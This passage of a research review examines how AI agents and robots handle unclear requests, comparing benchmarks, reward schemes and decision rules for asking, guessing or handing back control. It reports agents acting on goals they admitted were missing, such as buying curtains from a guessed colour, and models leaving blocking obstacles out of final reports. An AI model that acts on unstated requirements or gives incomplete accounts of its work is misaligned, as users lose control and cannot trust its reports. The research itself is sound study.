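| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Some of these actions were reasonable. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can guess what comes next, and opening the safe does little harm. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when a household snapshot suggested a concrete next step like this, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. So its questions came mostly when the next step was unclear. That is a poor trigger for noticing a missing concept, because the coffee robot can always continue by going over the laptop.

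The shop results are harder to excuse. In one snapshot, the agent had just selected grey on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, but it treated the agent's own click as evidence that the user required grey ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains.

Recognising the gap also did not reliably stop a model from acting. DeepSeek took 960 actions in the shop and acknowledged in 920 of them that the user's requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which Liu and colleagues used as a judge, classified all 920 as depending on those missing requirements. Models show much the same pattern when they internally register a name as unknown but answer questions about it anyway.

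It is unclear how far these results apply to a missing concept. The test made the gap unusually easy to notice, because "xxxx" is plainly meaningless, whereas a family's private word may look like any other. But the models also joined each task halfway through, with a history that suggested what to do next. They would probably ask more often if "xxxx" were the first thing a user typed.

Training may be part of the reason models neglect what the user asked for. A model that learns from recorded tasks can predict the next action from the user's request or from the pattern of earlier actions, and training rewards both equally. When researchers trained seven models this way, the models gradually paid less attention to the words of the task and more to what they could currently see. When the researchers swapped in a different task for which the recorded action was wrong, the models became more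 likely to take that action anyway as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put a phone in a drawer.

Their remedy measures how much the task matters to the model's predictions. For each recorded response, they calculate

ρ = prediction error under a similar but different task / prediction error under the true task

Suppose the errors are 0.75 and 0.50 before training, so their ratio, ρ, is 1.5. If training lowers them to 0.22 and 0.20, the model predicts the response much better, but ρ falls to 1.1 and the task hardly affects the prediction. The method penalises any fall in ρ below its starting value. It raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. Those tasks all had complete descriptions, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would also ask more often when the description is useless.

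### When a detail is missing

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed less information, deleting one or two details from long tasks that agents could otherwise make good progress on, such as where to find a file or what counts as a top customer. They then gave each agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The user knew the deleted details and would discuss nothing else. The table shows results for four of the five models on 100 tasks that involve outside software tools. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

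| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 gained about as much as Opus 4.5 but asked roughly twice as many questions. Among attempts in which the agent asked at least one question, a language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38%, Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro asked too little in 27%. The Gemini figures understate the problem because they exclude attempts in which the agent asked nothing. On a set of software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions.

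The prompt can change this behaviour considerably. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help and that it should not guess. It asked 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and otherwise make reasonable assumptions. Its gain in partial progress was 25.6 percentage points with the first prompt and 16.7 with the second.

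Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file". This could be harder for agents than deleting the detail, because they often assumed a wrong meaning with confidence. An agent could confidently misread "the good cup" in the same way.

One category of deletions, which covered jargon and unstated business knowledge, came closer to removing a concept. On the software-tool tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time without this information, and asking for it did not raise that rate. The percentages suggest there were only about 12 such tasks. The models may also have already known the jargon or worked it out from context, in which case they weren't missing the concept.

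*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares missing details with details that can be read in more than one way. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints (rules such as which data the agent may open) were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total.

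Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers scored each run in which an agent asked a question as that agent's average success rate on the complete version of the task. Suppose an agent asks in 30 of 100 runs and succeeds in 10 of the other 70. If it succeeds 80% of the time with full information, the estimate is 10 + 30 × 0.8 = 34 successes. With full information, the agents in the study succeeded 76.5% of the time on average.

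| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Estimated gain from answers | Success when missing | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 6.6 points | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | 27.8% | 6.6 points | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 3.1 points | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, since an agent without a goal often has to stop. A missing constraint gives an agent no such reason to stop, and agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full information, but followed the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs. It is somewhat harsh to fault an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it about, but this is the closest these benchmarks come to the laptop case, in which the task looks complete and what the person cares about never comes up.

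The estimates are probably too optimistic for cases where the agent lacks the concept. They assume that the user supplies everything the original request left out and that the agent then performs as if it had known all along. A family may need several attempts to explain what they mean by "dignified", and the assistant may still misapply the word.

How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate isn't necessarily a property of the model.

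### Stating an assumption and proceeding

An assistant can also tell the person how it has interpreted the request and carry on. It might write, "I've taken 'dignified' to mean no slideshow and no music." The family can correct this in seconds, and they haven't had to wait if the guess was right.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how often research agents do this. These agents search the web and academic papers for a long time, then write a report. To find out what people leave out, the team collected questions from three junior researchers, who reworded them until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked a limit on the topic's scope in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

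The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in existing benchmarks. For example, they changed a question about traps made by *Duddingtonia flagrans* into one about traps made by "a fungus". This is nearly the reverse of an agent lacking a concept, because the user lacks the word and the agent may well have the concept but cannot tell that the user means it. The table shows how the agents responded on the largest of the three benchmarks.

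| Agent | Information obscured | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Technical terms | 0.4% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DR Tulu | All three kinds | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Technical terms | 9.5% | 10.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | All three kinds | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Technical terms | 0.4% | 6.7% | 92.9% |
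| Tongyi DeepResearch | All three kinds | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that a request was unclear. But a question about how a fungus makes traps makes sense on its own, and an agent that answers it broadly hasn't obviously done anything wrong. DR Tulu's public version also couldn't hold a multi-turn conversation, so it had little reason to ask clarifying questions.

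The answers fitted the original questions much less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources would find nothing wrong. The agents' search queries also contained more words that came from neither the question nor any document they had read, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps with whatever their training made most likely.

Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of the four conditions, the answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the most serious gaps, and answers with such gaps would be worse whatever the agent did. The main advantage of stating an assumption is that somebody can correct it, but the benchmark scored each report against the original question, with no reader to make corrections. It could therefore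 hardly have detected a benefit.

The person also needs to know what the model assumed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Although a missing file is only a missing detail, a model that leaves it out of its final report might also leave out a guess about what a word meant.

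### Measuring what a question reveals

Several groups now train models to ask better questions. To do so, they need a score for how useful a question was, and many start from information gain. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected information gain of a question as

expected gain = uncertainty about the goal before asking − average uncertainty after the reply

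Uncertainty here is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible goal. Suppose someone asks for a figure from a table that covers two years, and the model assigns a 60% probability to 2018 and 40% to 2019. Its uncertainty is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits. The answer to "Which year?" removes all of this uncertainty, so the gain is 0.97 bits. If the question is instead a request for "more context" and the person just repeats the original request, the gain is zero.

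This works when a detail is missing, but it can fail badly when a concept is missing. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to "the good cup" meaning the most expensive one. Then no question has any expected gain, even one that would reveal that the person means the cup their daughter made. Expected gain has the same limitation as Bayes' rule, because it covers only the goals to which the model already assigns some probability.

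During training, however, the researchers know the right answer and can score a question by how much the reply helps the model find it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do this in a method called CIGAsk. For each question, they compare the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = ln P(right answer, given the reply) − ln P(right answer, with the reply left out)

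They limit this gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiply it by 0.3 to get the reward. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| Question and reply | Probability of the right answer | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year; the person says 2019 | 40% → 95% | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Asks for more context; the person repeats the request | 40% → 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Asks what a term means; the person explains a private use of it | 0.1% → 50% | 6.2, reduced to 2 | 0.60 |

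Unlike expected gain, this score can reward a question that uncovers something the model had almost ruled out. But the upper limit reduces this incentive, because any reply that makes the right answer more than about 7.4 times as probable earns the same reward. Uncovering a private meaning may therefore not earn a higher reward than settling an ordinary ambiguity.

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model. When the researchers instead used the model they were training, the scores shifted as it changed, and the model ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

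The second reward teaches the model when to ask. Each training request is labeled as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but gets no bonus for answering one directly.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about financial tables, where the missing information was typically a detail such as a year. A larger model, GPT-4o, played the user and was given the user's intended meaning. The table compares versions of the trained model with the untrained model, which the researchers prompted to choose between asking and answering.

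| Version | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality after asking (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33% | 41% | 0.42 |
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Without the reward for informative replies | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Without the reward for asking at the right time | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Neither reward | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

With only a prompt, the model asked for clarification more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones. Training reversed this, but the trained model still asked for clarification on 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, roughly three in five of the trained model's questions were unnecessary. On general trivia, it asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of questions.

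A question that looks good may still elicit little information. Deng and colleagues trained a small model to step in with questions while another agent handled customer-service tasks. In one comparison, the agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without help, 17.8% with a questioner trained on information gain, and 13.2% with a questioner trained on a language model's ratings of its questions. During training, the simulated user had to withhold information unless a question was specific. Otherwise, the questioner could earn high rewards by asking vague questions.

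### When the answer doesn't help

A clarifying question can reveal something about the user without helping with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the person prefers would not help the agent choose, but asking when they have to arrive could settle the choice.

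CLEAT therefore scores a question by how much it improves the result:

value of a question = average score after asking it − average score after carrying on without it

The researchers estimate a question's value by replaying a task several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some replays the agent asks the question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. If the average score is 0.5 when the agent carries on, 1.0 when it asks about arrival time and 0.5 when it asks about the airline, then the arrival-time question has a value of 0.5 and the airline question has a value of 0. The researchers train a small additional model to predict these values, and the agent then asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

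The value of a question changes as the agent improves. A better agent can make more use of a reply, but it may also manage better without one, so the researchers keep measuring that value during training. When they instead chose the training questions by information gain, the resulting agent's success on airline tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task itself.

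On a mix of vague and complete instructions, CLEAT correctly judged whether to ask for clarification 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.74% for the same model without training and 77.47% for the best competing method. It was less successful at getting all the important details. It recovered about 68% of the missing details in the vague instructions, weighted by importance. In a separate test of requests with missing information, it got everything it needed in only 35% of cases.

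These tests cover missing details and some requests based on false premises. CLEAT might be less suited to missing concepts because it chooses what to ask about from a list of at most six topics, prepared by a component that doesn't learn. If that list never includes asking what a word means, CLEAT cannot learn that the question is useful. Even if the question is on the list, its measured value depends on whether the agent can use the reply. An agent that asks what "dignified" means but cannot apply the explanation would learn to treat the question as useless.

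### Questions that people can answer

A useful question must also be one the person can answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using software bug reports from which they had removed information such as error messages or the steps that trigger the bug. Someone who reports a bug can usually say which version of Python they use, but they probably don't know the order in which parts of the program run.

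The researchers trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to ask questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Its reward has four equal parts. Questions score well if the report doesn't already answer them, if they are specific and varied, if the person can answer them, and if they seek the kinds of information most closely linked to a successful repair. CLARITI learned, for example, to ask about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

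| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5 did. Its main improvement was asking about 40% fewer questions. Sometimes it asked none, as with one bug where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions.

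In the evaluation of CLARITI, a question counted as answerable only if the original bug report contained the answer. By this measure, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5. But a real user might know much more than they wrote down. This matters for missing concepts, because people rarely define the words they use every day. If a report mentioned "the slow screen" without saying which screen that was, a question about it would count as unanswerable, although the person who wrote the report could answer it at once. Training on this reward could therefore discourage a model from asking the questions it needs to ask when it lacks a concept.

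### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under its 2025 versions, a model should usually give its best answer to an unclear request, stating its assumptions and any important uncertainty so that the user can redirect it. It should ask a question first if essential information is missing or if the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

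Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and ask for clarification when they are genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime or making choices that are clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action.

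Both documents leave a lot to the model's judgment. This is reasonable when the model understands what is at stake, but a model that lacks the person's concept may not. For example, adding a slideshow to a memorial lunch doesn't look destructive or costly, so an assistant could follow either document carefully and still see no reason to ask.

Little public evidence exists about how often deployed agents stop to ask for clarification. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that agents in real use are less reluctant to ask than the "xxxx" test might imply. But counting an agent's questions doesn't show how often it should have asked and didn't, and an agent is especially likely not to ask when it lacks the concept a person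 intends.

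## What should decide between the responses

Each of the four responses is best in some circumstances. In most cases, the choice between them depends on the answers to four questions about the person, the task and the system.

| Question | Response favoured by "yes" | Response favoured by "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person convey the concept? | Asking them to teach the feature | Demonstrations if they can still do the task, otherwise handing back control |
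| Would a mistake cost more than an interruption? | Asking or handing back control | Guessing and accepting corrections |
| Is the person available? | Any response that involves them | Continuing conservatively, or stopping |
| Does the system's caution cover what it cannot represent? | Continuing conservatively | Stopping until someone can help |

### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

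Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research showed how to weigh a question against a mistake in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability, p, that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The expected utility of each option is

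p × (utility if the person has the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility if they don't)

The utilities in this table are invented.

| Option | Person wants an appointment | Person doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on work, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the person is in a hurry, failing to help is worse for them, so the program should step in at a lower p.

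*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. For each question the model could ask, the method estimates how much the answer would raise the expected utility of the model's best action. The model asks when that gain is larger than the penalty for asking. In tests on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, choosing flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96 in a guessing game in which never asking would have scored 0.

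Both methods need a list of possible goals. LookOut learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not, so it treated anyone who wanted to do something else with an email as not wanting an appointment. The coffee robot from the two-route example would do worse, because after two pushes it was 99% sure of a false explanation. That is well above the table's threshold for acting, so it would carry on without asking.

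### A comparison with invented numbers

Someone has just pushed the arm of a robot that is carrying coffee across a table, and the robot can guess why, ask for help or hand back control. Suppose that getting the coffee across safely earns 10 points and ruining a laptop loses 40. These numbers and those below are invented.

| Response | Chance of success | Cost to the person | Expected value | Expected value if a mistake costs only 2 |
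|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60% | 0 | −10 | 5.2 |
| Ask for the feature | 95% | 5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Ask for demonstrations | 85% | 6 | −3.5 | 2.2 |
| Hand back control | 100% | 8 | 2 | 2 |

For example, the value of asking for the feature is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 − 5 = 2.5. When a mistake does little harm, guessing becomes the best choice, because the person loses less from an occasional error than from teaching the AI.

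Asking is only slightly better than handing back control. If the person can teach the feature only well enough for 80% success, the value of asking falls to −5 and handing back control is better. The two are equal at 94%, a demanding standard for someone who has never taught a robot. But if the robot will use the feature in ten similar tasks, the lesson subtracts only 0.5 per task, and the success rate at which the two are equal falls to 85%.

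If nobody is available, the robot can stop, which is worth 0, or take a cautious route, which is worth 4 if the laptop is unharmed and −40 if it isn't. If the route keeps enough distance from everything to protect the laptop 95% of the time, its value is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 40 = 1.8, so it beats stopping. At 80%, its value is −4.8 and the robot should stop. The break-even point is about 91%.

### Whether the person can convey the concept

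In the experiments with feature traces, participants learned what to convey before they were tested on how well they conveyed it, so the results show little about how someone with only a vague sense that something is wrong would do. But there is evidence that people often leave out the crucial fact even when it is in front of them.

In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with an AI agent that planned things like delivery routes and staff schedules. Each person had notes containing facts the agent lacked, such as that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact needed to correct it. A language model given a simple prompt to play the same role left out the fact in only 7% of replies.

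The participants were role-playing, and the rules allowed them to answer only questions about specific objects, so a real dispatcher might be more forthcoming. Even so, the gap is a reason to distrust tests of clarifying questions that rely on simulated users, as many do. A person who says only "no, not like that" gives the robot little more information than another push would.

Someone who can't explain a concept may be able to demonstrate it, but demonstrations can also take more effort than they appear to. A person who can easily carry a cup around a laptop may struggle to make a robot arm do it. In the experiments of *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), people failed at least five times on average while producing ten successful demonstrations.

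### What questions cost people

Rubavicius and colleagues assigned each question a penalty by hand, based on the number of objects and terms in it. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, instead measured how much a question burdens the person. Their robot, which feeds people who cannot feed themselves, has six ways of picking up a piece of food and can ask the person which to use.

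The researchers had 106 people answer a robot's questions, often while doing another task, to predict how tiring a question would be. The participants included 14 people with limited mobility and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. The robot then asked for help only when its uncertainty about the best way to pick up a food outweighed the predicted burden. In a test with 19 people and three foods, it succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and it increased people's workload 47% less than one that always asked. Most of its questions were about banana slices, which are soft and difficult to pick up.

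A robot that tries to spare people effort can also ask too few questions to feed them reliably. People with limited mobility and the therapists reported a slightly higher average workload than the other participants (0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1). In simulation, a robot that used predictions based on their answers asked questions about 33% of foods, compared with 87% for a robot that used the other participants' answers. The first robot's average success score was 0.34, and the second's was 0.67. The one participant in the real test who had limited mobility reported a low workload throughout, possibly because this person was used to asking for help.

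The timing of questions also matters. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people wear smart glasses while they tidied objects and taught a robot who owned each object, what it was for and where it belonged. People either decided for themselves what to teach, answered the robot's questions after tidying, or answered them while tidying. They rated the burden of each arrangement from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

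| Burden | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The robot's questions thus spared people from working out what information it still lacked, without adding to their overall workload. Eleven of the 18 people liked being asked during the task best, and the evidence that this was more disruptive than being asked afterwards is weak (p = 0.046 for that comparison, but p = 0.096 across all three arrangements). However, all the participants were between 19 and 33, the objects weren't their own, and tidying is easy to interrupt.

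Interruptions are more disruptive when the work is demanding. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task caused more errors and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10–15 minutes when fixing a bug and 30–60 minutes when working on architecture or security. So the few seconds a person spends answering a question can be the smallest part of the disruption it causes.

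But not asking causes people trouble too. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people objected or corrected it after about 46% of their prompts. They also interrupted it slightly more often than it asked, whereas Anthropic had reported that it asked more often than people interrupted on its most complex tasks. Many of those corrections probably had nothing to do with a missing question, but people may still have to step in often when an agent rarely asks.

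### When nobody can answer

People are often only partly available, and LookOut was designed for this. If someone ignored its question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then withdrew. It also estimated from a message's length when the person would finish reading it, and waited until then to offer help.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and left the choice to the person. The coffee robot could similarly set the cup down on the near side of the table. This finishes only part of the job, but the robot does not have to know why the person pushed it.

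If the robot goes further, the cautious route's margin may be too small. Taking that risk is reasonable only if the robot's input registers what needs protecting, as a camera image registers a laptop. Otherwise the robot should stop.

### Using the responses in sequence

A robot can choose a different response for each task. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes COIL, a planner that looks ahead over a series of tasks. For each task, the robot can act, ask about a preference, ask to be taught by demonstration, or hand the task over to the person. The researchers set penalties for these choices and for mistakes, such as 80 for a task the person does and 100 for a mistake. The table shows what COIL did, on average, with 15 tasks in a simulated grid world.

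| Cost of a lesson | Lessons requested | Tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 13.2 |

When the cost of a lesson was set to 100, COIL asked for lessons about objects that would come up again and left the objects that appeared only once to the person. It asked about a preference only if the robot was going to do the task itself.

COIL also tracks whether lessons work. It keeps one count for successes and one for failures, and estimates the chance that a lesson will succeed by dividing the success count by the sum of the two. If both counts start at 1, a single failed lesson lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. On a real conveyor belt, the robot could not learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface interfered with the camera. COIL assigned all the mugs to the person from then on, while a competing planner kept requesting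 the same lesson.

The invented numbers from the coffee example show why this flexibility is valuable. Suppose that 70% of people can teach the laptop feature well enough for 95% success, that the other 30% can teach it only well enough for 80%, and that a free, reliable test reveals which level the teaching reached. The table gives the expected value of three strategies.

| Strategy | One task | Two tasks |
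|---|---|---|
| Always hand back control | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask for a lesson and rely on it | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Ask for a lesson, test it, and hand back control if it failed | 0.85 | 6.7 |

For a single task, the lesson isn't worth the trouble. For two tasks, the best strategy is to try a lesson and hand back control if it fails. Real tests take effort and aren't fully reliable, because a robot that has learned the wrong feature may pass one by luck.

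The order of the responses can matter too. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a robot learns at least as much when it collects demonstrations before asking people to compare movements as when it does the reverse. The robot chooses its comparisons, so it can aim them at whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The proof covers only the weights of features the robot already has.

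In software tasks, *SWE-Clar* (2026) found that agents did better when they asked all their questions before writing any code than when they could also ask along the way. One model succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked all its questions first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and three. One possible explanation is that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This result supports asking early about any word the system already suspects it doesn't understand. Asking early doesn't help when the gap first appears in the middle of a task, as when the person pushes the robot's arm.

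### Estimates from a system that lacks the concept

The comparison above used the true probabilities, which the robot doesn't have. Without a laptop feature, it sees nothing that could go wrong on the straight route and no loss of 40. If it is sure of its route, its own calculation looks like this:

| Response | Value by the robot's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with its best guess | 10 | −10 |
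| Ask for the feature | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hand back control | 2 | 2 |

The robot ranks the worst response first. It calculates that asking would lose 5 for no benefit, because it expects the answer to change nothing. Situational confidence only partly corrects this. The robot can infer from a low β that it has not understood the push, but not what is at stake. β could be the same for a push to save a laptop and a push to save a paper napkin.

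Tang and colleagues measure the value of a missing fact by comparing two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which it doesn't. They find the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, measured as a share of the best possible reward in each version. That loss is the fact's value, called its regret. In the original coffee example, the detour loses 23% if the person doesn't mind about the laptop (1.02 against 1.32) and nothing if they do. The straight route loses nothing in the first case and 59% in the second (0.42 against 1.02). The detour is therefore the safer plan, and the regret is 0.23. For a second laptop on a shelf that neither route passes, the regret is zero. But a robot that lacks the concept can't do this calculation, because it can describe only one of the two versions.

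Even with familiar concepts, language models are poor at judging which facts matter. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding ones that didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the unimportant ones before submitting a plan. On the larger tasks, they were not meaningfully more likely to uncover the important ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models tested, lost 3% of the possible value on average when it had all the facts, but 60% when it had to ask for them.

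Some simple rules work without these estimates. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people. An obedient robot doesn't need to know what the detour is worth, as long as it understands the order.

Another rule is to let the person decide when the AI should ask, act or pause. LookOut let users choose the thresholds for asking and acting. A household could tell its robot to pause after any push it can't explain, however much it expects to gain by continuing. The people who live there know about the laptop, so they can judge better than the robot how much caution is worth the delay. COIL's rule of handing over a task after failed lessons is similarly robust, provided the failures are as visible as a dropped mug. A feature that is slightly wrong may go unnoticed.

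The robot can also show its plan before carrying it out. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, and nearly all its first plans were impossible to carry out. With up to two chances to revise, its average loss fell from 98% to 62%. The other models also improved, mostly on the smaller tasks. A person can reject a plan just by recognising that it is wrong, and a drawing of the arm's path over the laptop makes that easy. The family planning the memorial lunch could strike out the slideshow without defining "dignified".

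All these rules need a person at some point. When nobody is there, the robot can't reliably tell whether its margin would protect the laptop 95% of the time or 80%, so it should put the cup down if the coffee can wait.
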